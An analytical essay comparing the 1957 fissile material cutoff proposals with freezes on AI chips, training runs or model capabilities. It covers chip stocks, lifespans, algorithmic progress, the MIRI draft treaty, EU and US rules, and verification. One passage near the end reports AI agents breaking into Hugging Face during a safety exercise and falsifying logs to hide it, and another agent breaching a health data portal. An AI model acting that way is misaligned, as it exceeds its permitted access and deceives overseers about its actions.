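In 2008 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, proposed a compromise between counting all existing stocks and counting none. Governments would declare their existing civilian stocks, military material they had designated as surplus, and highly enriched uranium for submarine reactors, and place them under safeguards. They could leave the material in their weapons uncounted. This would block the easiest way to make new bombs from old material without requiring the full accounting that had seemed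 impossible in the 1950s.

#### Pakistan's objection

Pakistan wants the treaty to deal with existing stocks because it fears that India has more material. It also objects to the exemption that nuclear exporters gave India in 2008, which lets India import uranium for its civilian reactors and so leaves more of its own uranium for weapons. Burr thinks Pakistan is in much the same position as the Soviet Union was in the 1960s. He also reports that some analysts suspected China of hiding behind Pakistan's objection.

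In the 1960s a cutoff would have restricted both the United States and the Soviet Union, because both were still producing fissile material for weapons. Now the United States, Russia, Britain and France have stopped, and NPT members without nuclear weapons have promised not to make any such material. The burden of a ban would fall almost entirely on the few countries that still produce it, mainly India, Pakistan and North Korea.

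Delay has not clearly helped Pakistan. Outside estimates gave Pakistan 70 to 90 warheads and India 60 to 80 in 2010, and about 170 and 180 respectively in 2025. Both countries have more than they would have had under an early ban. Warhead counts also leave out one of the stocks that worry Pakistan, India's large reserve of plutonium from power reactors, some of which is outside international safeguards.

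#### Where the treaty stands in 2026

In a March 2022 decision, the Conference on Disarmament acknowledged its "longstanding impasse" (reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). NTI still listed the negotiations as not begun when it stopped updating its page in April 2026.

Supporters have kept raising the subject elsewhere. Ministers from a group of governments that support a treaty met at the United Nations in September 2025 (United Nations, *The Friends of Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). Eighteen countries and the European Union also submitted a working paper, *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons*, for the 2026 NPT review. Britain was the only nuclear power among the countries listed as sponsors.

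The review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the war in Iran and the reluctance of the five nuclear powers to discuss disarmament seriously. Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the final draft forward for adoption. An agreed text would have helped the cutoff treaty's supporters, but it could not have started negotiations by itself, because India and Pakistan do not belong to the NPT and Pakistan would have kept its veto in Geneva.

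The International Panel on Fissile Materials' latest estimates, from the mid-2020s, are that the world has roughly 1,240 tons of highly enriched uranium and 560 tons of separated plutonium. About 140 tons of the plutonium, or 17,500 significant quantities, is in weapons or available for them. Russia and the United States own more than nine-tenths of the uranium. Russia has never published its total stock of highly enriched uranium, and the panel's estimate of about 680 tons could be off by 120 tons either way. If that uranium is 90 percent enriched, 120 tons is more than 4,300 significant quantities.

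## What would a freeze on new AI chips or training runs leave in place?

A freeze on new AI chips in mid-2026 would have left companies and governments with chips equal to about 31 million Nvidia H100s, every model they had already trained, and everything they knew about training better ones. These assets would be harder to limit than the plutonium the 1957 proposals exempted. Chips supply computation every year, anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, and researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

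### Chips, training runs, weights and algorithms

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Engineers count these calculations as floating-point operations, or FLOP, and rate a chip by how many it can do per second. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, converts chips into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. It compares how many operations per second each chip can do at low (8-bit) precision. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

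In a training run, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This can take months on thousands of chips. The finished weights are a computer file. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the same kinds of chips. According to Epoch AI, the computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it has been able to estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations.

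Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. If a new training method reaches the same test scores with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled.

A chip is more like a reactor than like plutonium. A reactor makes plutonium year after year, and a chip supplies the computation that developers turn into weights. The 1957 cutoff would have stopped existing reactors from producing material for weapons. A freeze on new chips would be more like banning new reactors while letting the old ones run, so the stock of plutonium would keep growing.

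### How large the exempt stock would be

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. Assuming a three-month delay between sale and use, most of the other 4 million were awaiting installation. Like the nuclear pipeline, these chips could still be brought into use after a freeze on sales, but their owners could not switch them on under a freeze on the number in operation.

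The same estimates imply sales of about 12 million by mid-2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the stock then grew 2.6-fold by mid-2026, to 31 million. If it grew at the same rate for another year, it would reach about 81 million, and a freeze negotiated over that year would exempt more new chips than the industry had sold in all the years before it. The American warhead stockpile took two years to more than double, from 1957 to 1959, the period over which Stassen's cutoff would have waited for inspectors.

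Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the AI computing capacity manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A freeze would therefore prevent a lot of growth, even though it would exempt a large existing stock.

A freeze on new chips would not necessarily stop the leading developers from gaining computing power. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of what was running worldwide, and the five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half. Under a freeze, OpenAI could still rent chips from companies that use them for other work. Anthropic, for example, recently agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A limit on the world's total computing power would not limit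 any one company's unless it also restricted such deals.

The chips exempt from a freeze would also be concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Of the capacity sold since 2022, 72 percent ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That ratio of about 7 to 1 is close to the American lead over the Soviet Union in warheads in 1957.

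### Three possible freezes

A government could freeze chips, training runs or the capability of models. Each would leave different things in use:

| Freeze | Existing chips | New chips | Existing models | New models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new chips | Usable | Banned | Usable | Allowed, using existing chips |
| No training runs above a threshold | Usable | Allowed | Usable | Allowed if the run is small enough |
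| No new models beyond a capability level | Usable | Allowed | Usable | Allowed up to that level |

#### No new chips

Developers could still train models of any size the existing chips could support. They could move chips from smaller sites to larger ones, link several sites for one run, or train for longer. They could also get better results from a finished model by using more computation on each problem.

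The size of the exempt stock depends partly on what the chips are used for. Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, since newer chips also have better memory and faster connections. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as its older H200. In a test with the model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Two countries with equal numbers of H100-equivalents could therefore run considerably different numbers of agents.

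#### No training runs above a threshold

A freeze on training runs above a threshold is the closest of the three to the 1957 cutoff, because it stops one kind of production and leaves existing products alone. Chip factories could keep operating, and developers could use all the new chips for inference and for runs below the threshold.

Much would depend on how the rule defined a run. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a company already has a model that took 5 × 10^26 to train. If the rule counts only new operations, the company can add 10^25 FLOP of training to its old model, save the result, and start another run from there. If the rule counts all the operations that went into a model, the company can't train the old model any further, but it can still use that model to help train smaller ones.

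Training runs already under way raise the same problem as the weapons "in course of manufacture" in the June 1957 position paper. If companies may finish any run they have started, they have a reason to start the largest one they can just before the freeze.

#### No new models beyond a capability level

A capability limit more directly addresses what most people worry about, and it doesn't loosen as developers become more efficient. But someone has to decide which capabilities to measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads its general capabilities index with a score of 166, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164. If a treaty set the limit at Astra's general score, a developer could build a model better at software engineering than any existing one, as long as weaker performance in other areas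 kept its general score within the limit.

Even a well-measured limit would not restrict the number of models in use. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At the low end, a company with the same budget could do nine times as much work a year later, using models no more capable than before.

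### How long chips last

A chip freeze would gradually shrink the exempt stock if nobody could replace broken chips. The rate is uncertain because chips leave service both when they fail and when their owners no longer want them.

The best-known failure figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that over 54 days Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors or the links between them and 72 from faulty memory. If each of these 220 interruptions had permanently disabled one chip, the rate would be:

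220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 percent a year

This probably overstates permanent losses, because an operator can often restart or repair a chip that has interrupted a run. It also comes from one cluster of fairly new chips, and older chips might fail more often.

Other evidence on how long chips last is mixed. Shilov reports in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* that an unnamed Google architect expected data-centre chips to last only one to three years. Goedecke, a software engineer, collected examples of chips lasting longer. Google has said that some of its AI chips were still running at full use after eight years, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. Goedecke also cites an anonymous commenter whose academic cluster lost less than 20 percent of its chips in six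 years, or under 4 percent a year. The anonymous comment is weak evidence, and the two companies have an interest in persuading investors that chips last.

Epoch AI assumes that AI chips typically last three to six years. Experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) thought chips could train large models for 18 months to three years and then do less demanding work for several more years.

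These estimates describe a market in which better chips keep arriving. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited electricity can earn more by replacing working chips with ones that do more computation per watt. An H100 becomes worthless once its computation sells for less than its power and cooling cost. Under a freeze, owners could not buy better chips and the price of computation would probably rise, so they would keep old chips much longer. They could also run them less hard and take parts from broken machines.

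I would expect the losses under a freeze to be nearer the failure rates than the rates at which companies now replace chips.

If 9 percent of chips failed each year, half would be gone after a little over seven years. At 4 percent, it would take about 17. In this respect chips are more like tritium than plutonium. American officials left tritium out of their proposed cutoff to keep existing weapons working, and an AI treaty would similarly have to settle whether to allow replacement chips. If owners could replace each failed chip with a newer, faster one, total computing capacity would grow even though the number of chips stayed the same.

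### Copying and reusing weights

A trained model's weights don't wear out. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The owner can make another copy for almost nothing, whereas a second kilogram of plutonium takes as much reactor time to produce as the first.

| Asset | Loss in a year | Can the owner copy it? | How much use it gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
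| Plutonium-239 | About 0.003 percent | No | One weapon at a time |
| Tritium | About 5.5 percent | No | One weapon at a time |
| AI chip | Perhaps 4 to 9 percent of a large stock | No | About 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year for an H100 |
| Model weights | None, with backups | Yes | As many copies as the available chips can run |

The available chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once, so a chip freeze would indirectly restrict the use of weights. The other two freezes would not, because new chips could run more copies of the old models.

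Owners can also change weights. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or computer code, normally using a small fraction of the original computation. A government that exempted a model as it stood on the cutoff date might therefore also exempt hundreds of modified versions. A country could similarly refabricate a bomb, but it had to use up the old bomb to make the new one.

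Distillation transfers some of one model's ability to another by training the second on the first one's answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), a survey by a financial news site, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months over China, and that distillation by Chinese developers removes about half of that lead. The estimate is indirect and comes from a secondary source, and it is hard to separate distillation from other reasons why a competitor catches up. If it is roughly right, exempting a powerful model from a freeze also helps developers who never had the chips to train it. Distillation alone is much less useful for surpassing the best existing model, since the answers come from that model.

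The weights of some AI models are already public, and nobody can recall every copy. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as capable in cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. A freeze on models would therefore leave the public with cybersecurity abilities that were at the frontier only about half a year earlier.

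### How fast algorithms improve

Better weapon design also let a country make more bombs from the same plutonium, but each bomb still needed a minimum amount to sustain a chain reaction. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum amount of compute for training a capable model.

Estimates of the current rate of improvement differ widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and other researchers estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This means efficiency rose about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests and models on one scale, so that models could be compared even if they had not been run on the same tests. Its efficiency estimates were higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with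 them.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a much higher figure. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a level of ability that someone has already reached. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable and may be able to learn from the leader's outputs. A freeze could therefore do more to slow the most advanced models than to keep existing abilities away from other developers.

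The difference between these estimates matters a great deal for a training threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a permitted run can match what took 5 × 10^26 FLOP after log 50 ÷ log *g* years:

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a permitted run matches Grok 4 |
| --- | --- |
| 1.8-fold | 6.7 years |
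| 3-fold | 3.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 11 months |

A treaty could lower the threshold each year to compensate, but governments would have to agree on the rate. If they assumed a threefold gain and the real figure was tenfold, the permitted runs would still become about 3.3 times more effective every year.

### What a million old chips could do

Suppose a company has one million H100s when a chip freeze begins. This is a realistic number, since OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and the company gets 40 percent of that in practice. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the chips supply:

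10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year

That is about 25 times the estimate for Grok 4. The assumption of 40 percent is reasonable, since Meta achieved about 38 percent with Llama 3. The calculation uses the chip's speed for 16-bit operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so a company that could train entirely at that precision might get nearly twice as much computation.

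A company with customers can't use all its computation for training. If it used a quarter for its largest runs, it would have enough for about six Grok 4s a year. Grok 4 is also an old comparison, since it was released in July 2025. Developers have disclosed little about the size of newer runs, but if the fivefold annual growth continued, the largest run by October 2026 would have used about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The million chips could supply between three and four of those a year if all their computation went to training.

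To include wear and better algorithms, let *d* be the share of chips lost each year and *g* the annual gain in efficiency. After *t* years, the chips can do as much useful training as the following multiple of their first-year output:

relative output = ((1 − *d*) × *g*)^*t*

After three years the results are:

| Efficiency gain per year | 4 percent of chips lost a year | 9 percent | 30 percent |
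| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 1.2-fold | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| 60-fold | 191,000 | 163,000 | 74,000 |

The 60-fold row shows how much the estimates matter. MIRI's figure is for catching up with existing models, so the row is not a forecast for the best ones.

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the company could lose nearly a third of its chips every year and still do nine times as much useful training after three years. Whether algorithms keep improving therefore matters much more than whether chips last three years or eight. If the company loses 9 percent of its chips a year, efficiency has to rise by only about 10 percent a year to keep output from falling.

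A freeze could still slow progress considerably. If training computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, together they give a 15-fold gain each year. If the stock of chips is fixed and 9 percent fail each year, the annual gain falls to about 2.7-fold, and a developer needs about 2.7 years to make the progress it used to make in one. The slowdown might not begin at once, because developers could first move more of their existing chips into training.

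Efficiency might also improve more slowly. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and some methods can be shown to work only in large runs. Past gains came while the supply of chips was growing rapidly, so it is risky to assume the same rate without that growth. But the exempt chips could support a lot of experiments, and AI systems are taking over some of the researchers' work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month. In this calculation, the effect of a chip freeze depends most on how fast algorithms improve once the supply of chips stops growing, which nobody has observed.

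## How do AI laws and proposals treat existing chips and models, and who would accept such a bargain?

The European Union, the United States and a group of researchers at MIRI have each written rules that affect existing AI chips or models. All three would let owners keep most of them (lawyers call this grandfathering), but often on conditions that the 1957 proposals did not attach to old plutonium. Governments could count chips more easily than plutonium, but they would probably miss small groups of chips and could not count copies of model weights at all. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI but had not agreed to limit chips or training.

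### What the European Union exempts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI mostly as a product safety issue, so it doesn't limit chips or the amount of training. Article 111 sets out how the Act treats products that companies were selling before the rules applied. Lawmakers amended that article in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table also draws on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* for EU databases, and on FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

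| Already on the market | What the provider must do |
| --- | --- |
| High-risk systems in private use | Nothing, unless it significantly changes the design |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of certain large EU databases | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video, released before 2 August 2026 | Mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
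| Systems for uses the Act bans | Stop, whatever the system's age |

Only the first row lists a permanent exemption, which covers systems such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the regulation's preamble, the exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. A comparable rule in 1957 would have let governments keep making bombs of any design they had built before the cutoff.

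The July amendment also moved the deadline for hiring software and most other high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards were not ready. This gave companies 16 more months to put systems on the market and so exempt them. Stassen's wait for inspectors would similarly have enlarged the exempt stock of plutonium.

Whether an existing system stays exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. The law firm Cobalt complains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the regulation does not clarify this. The preamble of the original Act helps somewhat by equating a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment (the check a system must pass before sale). But an exempt system may never have had such an assessment, so there may be nothing to compare the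 change with. The rule also gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even when a new design would be safer.

California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar trigger. A developer must publish a safety report before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

### The MIRI draft treaty

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed a treaty that is much closer to a freeze. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. Chips and models that exist when the treaty takes effect could stay in use.

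But the owners of those chips would lose their privacy. Within 120 days, governments would have to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it in a declared site that inspectors could visit. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. They would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

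Under the draft, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. This closes a loophole that plutonium accounting left open, because a government could not explain a missing chip by claiming it had failed.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers could keep running old models of any size. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and many of their weights were public, so the draft's authors thought it impossible to stop people from using them. The draft would instead count any further training of an old model as "post-training" and limit it to 10^23 FLOP. This limit appears to apply to each run, so a developer might try several runs in a row. But American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse a suspicious series.

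Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth counting even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also expect that, without an inventory, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

American officials in the 1950s could live with that kind of suspicion because they had a large arsenal. Owning more chips would not give similar protection against what Scher and colleagues fear, which is that a single secret project could produce a system nobody can control. A government that sees AI mainly as an economic or military advantage would have less reason to share that fear and could tolerate more uncounted chips.

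The exemption would last only while a country stayed in the treaty. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its registered chips. This would be hard to enforce, since a government that leaves probably wants to use those chips. The draft cites North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### Old chips under American export rules

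The United States has taken a different approach to chips abroad, requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China and certain other countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

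The rule also covers some chips that are already in place, because it depends on who uses a chip now, whatever the chip's age. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre may need American authorisation if it later starts using its chips for such customers. Operators who already serve those customers have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

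That threat works only if the operators want more American chips. Washington's control over existing chips therefore depends partly on the supply of new ones, and a worldwide ban on new chips would remove that leverage.

### How governments could count chips

Inspectors could draw up a material balance for chips as they do for plutonium, but with much better records. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. Inspectors can also count chips individually, often by serial number, while they have to estimate how much plutonium is left in a plant's pipes.

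The stock is also young. If it grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as Li estimated, about 60 percent of it was less than a year old. Inspectors in 1957, by contrast, would have had to reconstruct more than a decade of production from the two governments' secret paper records.

Factory and sales records show who first bought a chip, but it may have changed hands since. To locate it now, inspectors would need other evidence, such as reports from data-centre owners and electricity records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

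Power use reveals large sites much better than small ones. The table assumes that each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The last column uses the assumptions of Scher and colleagues about training speed, which are optimistic for the developer:

| H100s in one place | Power needed | Chance of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
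| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably possible to find | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | No registration required | 2 years |

Inspectors might not find a site with 1,000 chips, which could break the training limit in less than two weeks. Even 16 unregistered chips would need only about 73 days to exceed the limit on retraining an old model. Better algorithms would also make these thresholds less effective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the danger that took 16 H100s to create at the start would take less than one after three years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban much of the research on better algorithms.

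#### Where a count could go wrong

Smugglers already move chips to places where official records don't show them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about this part of the stock. An Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), covers Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

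Inspectors could also miss chips that nobody has switched on, which were about a fifth of all chips sold as of the end of 2025. A government could keep some in a warehouse, where they would use no electricity and give off nothing like the krypton-85 that can reveal a reprocessing plant. Inspectors would have to rely on shipping records, spies or whistleblowers to find them.

Small percentage errors also become large quantities, as they did with plutonium. One percent of the 31 million H100-equivalents in existence in mid-2026 is 310,000, about as many as xAI has in Colossus 1. Together, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in roughly an hour. A cluster that large would be easy to find, so the missing chips would be most useful in groups of a few hundred or a few thousand.

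Model weights are much harder to count than chips or plutonium, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original untouched. Inspectors could at least check whether a model existed by the cutoff date. On that date, a developer could register a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. A model in use later with the same fingerprint would be unchanged. This test is better than the americium test for plutonium, which starts again whenever somebody purifies the metal, but it would not show how many copies exist.

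To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. They caution that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. Scher and colleagues propose starting with on-site inspectors and switching off any chips whose use can't be verified.

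### Who would gain from a freeze at today's ratio?

Suppose Epoch AI's estimates of the American and Chinese shares of computing capacity, 72 percent and about 10 percent, applied to the whole stock in mid-2026, and that both countries' stocks then grew 2.6-fold in a year:

| | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | 22 million H100-equivalents | 3 million | 7:1 | 19 million |
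| Mid-2027, with no freeze | 58 million | 8 million | 7:1 | 50 million |

A freeze in mid-2026 would have kept the ratio at about 7 to 1 but stopped the gap from growing by 31 million. China could see this as a gain if it expected to stay behind, but if it expected to catch up, a freeze would prevent that. The Soviet Union and later Pakistan objected to a production cutoff for the same reason.

Chinese leaders have some reason for optimism. Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. China's chip industry is growing, and the country generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, though the extra electricity helps only if China can get more chips to run.

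The United States has less to gain from a mutual freeze because it already restricts China's supply of chips without restricting its own. It would have to give up growth in its own supply for a limit on China that export controls already partly provide. Its position might change if smuggling or Chinese factories made those controls ineffective, since American officials would then have a shrinking lead to protect. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty.

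The ratio also depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. If a Chinese company rents chips that a Singapore firm owns in a Malaysian data centre, they would count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by owner and Chinese by user. The new American export rule goes by the user, which is sensible if the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can train, but rental contracts change much faster than data centres move.

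Rivals have accepted an unequal freeze before. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped adding launchers for long-range missiles and kept the ones they had. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 on land and the United States 1,054. American leaders could accept this because their country had more bombers and was putting several warheads on each missile. The two countries could also count each other's launchers by satellite. A chip freeze offers no obvious exchange of this kind, because the United States leads in both chips and the most capable models.

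Countries with few chips would be in a position similar to France's in 1957. At an AI conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping warned that unequal access to the technology could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Scher and colleagues propose offering these countries access to monitored chips if they join and refusing to sell them chips if they don't. Owners of large data centres might benefit from a freeze on new chips, which would make their existing ones scarcer, but Nvidia would lose most of its business.

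### Does an announced date cause stockpiling?

American export controls are a rough test, because Chinese companies have several times expected to lose access to chips. In May 2020 the United States announced that foreign factories using American technology would need a licence to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. It exempted chips already in production if the factories delivered them within 120 days. Huawei took deliveries until the deadline in mid-September. The exemption resembled the one for weapons "in course of manufacture" in the June 1957 position paper, except that the Americans now specified both when production must have started and when it had to end.

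A second case began in late 2022, when the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and Nvidia designed a slower one, the A800, to comply with the rules. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. They did so partly because they feared further controls. In October the United States restricted the A800 as well. It first gave 30 days' notice, but within a week it told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately. The companies could no longer count on receiving the chips they had ordered for 2024.

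Much the same happened with the H20, the next chip that Nvidia designed for China. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. In April the US government immediately began requiring a licence to export it. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending that month, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had committed to buy.

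These cases suggest that buyers order early when they expect a ban. They don't show how much of the buying was extra, because demand for AI chips was already rising quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Stockpiling is also limited because factories can make only so many chips and a government can act before the chips are delivered.

A mutual freeze would be harder to impose by surprise, since the talks would probably be public and take months or years. The largest American companies already buy about as many chips as they can get, so a deadline a few months away might not increase total production much. A deadline two years away, like Stassen's, would give manufacturers time to expand. Under rules like the EU's, companies could also respond to a deadline by releasing products before they were ready.

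A treaty could discourage stockpiling during negotiations by setting its cutoff date before they began. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, most industrial countries measured their cuts in greenhouse gases against their 1990 emissions, so they could not raise their limits by polluting more during the negotiations. A chip treaty could exempt only chips sold before the talks began. Sales records and serial numbers make this feasible for chips, whereas in 1957 neither government could have proved when it had made a particular kilogram of plutonium.

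### The arguments for and against exempting existing assets

The best argument for exempting existing chips is that it would speed up an agreement. Sales are growing so quickly that the chips sold during a year of negotiation over old ones could add more computing power than the old ones have.

An exemption would also save the American government money, because Scher and colleagues say it would have to compensate owners if it took their chips. At their price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 22 million would cost roughly $700 billion, though the real figure would be lower because newer chips cost less for the same amount of computing. Companies that could keep their chips and models would also have less reason to fight the treaty.

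A country that kept its chips could also resume forbidden training soon after leaving an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still proposed keeping the chips because they wanted people to go on using existing AI and were optimistic that inspection and enforcement would stop a country that broke the rules.

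Exempting existing models assumes that none of them is already too dangerous to use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that if one were, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive inspection. The assumption looked safer in November 2025 than it did a year later. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. VOA also reports that Australia says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Neither incident was close to the catastrophe that Scher and colleagues fear, but a treaty that exempted every existing model would have exempted the models involved.

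The case for letting owners keep their chips is stronger than the case for leaving the chips uncounted. Governments could make a fairly good inventory of the chips in large data centres, an option American officials lacked for stocks of fissile material in 1957. An inventory would help governments enforce almost any limit they agreed on later.

### The American–Chinese talks of autumn 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The two governments also planned a regular dialogue, starting in November. A Chinese spokesman welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

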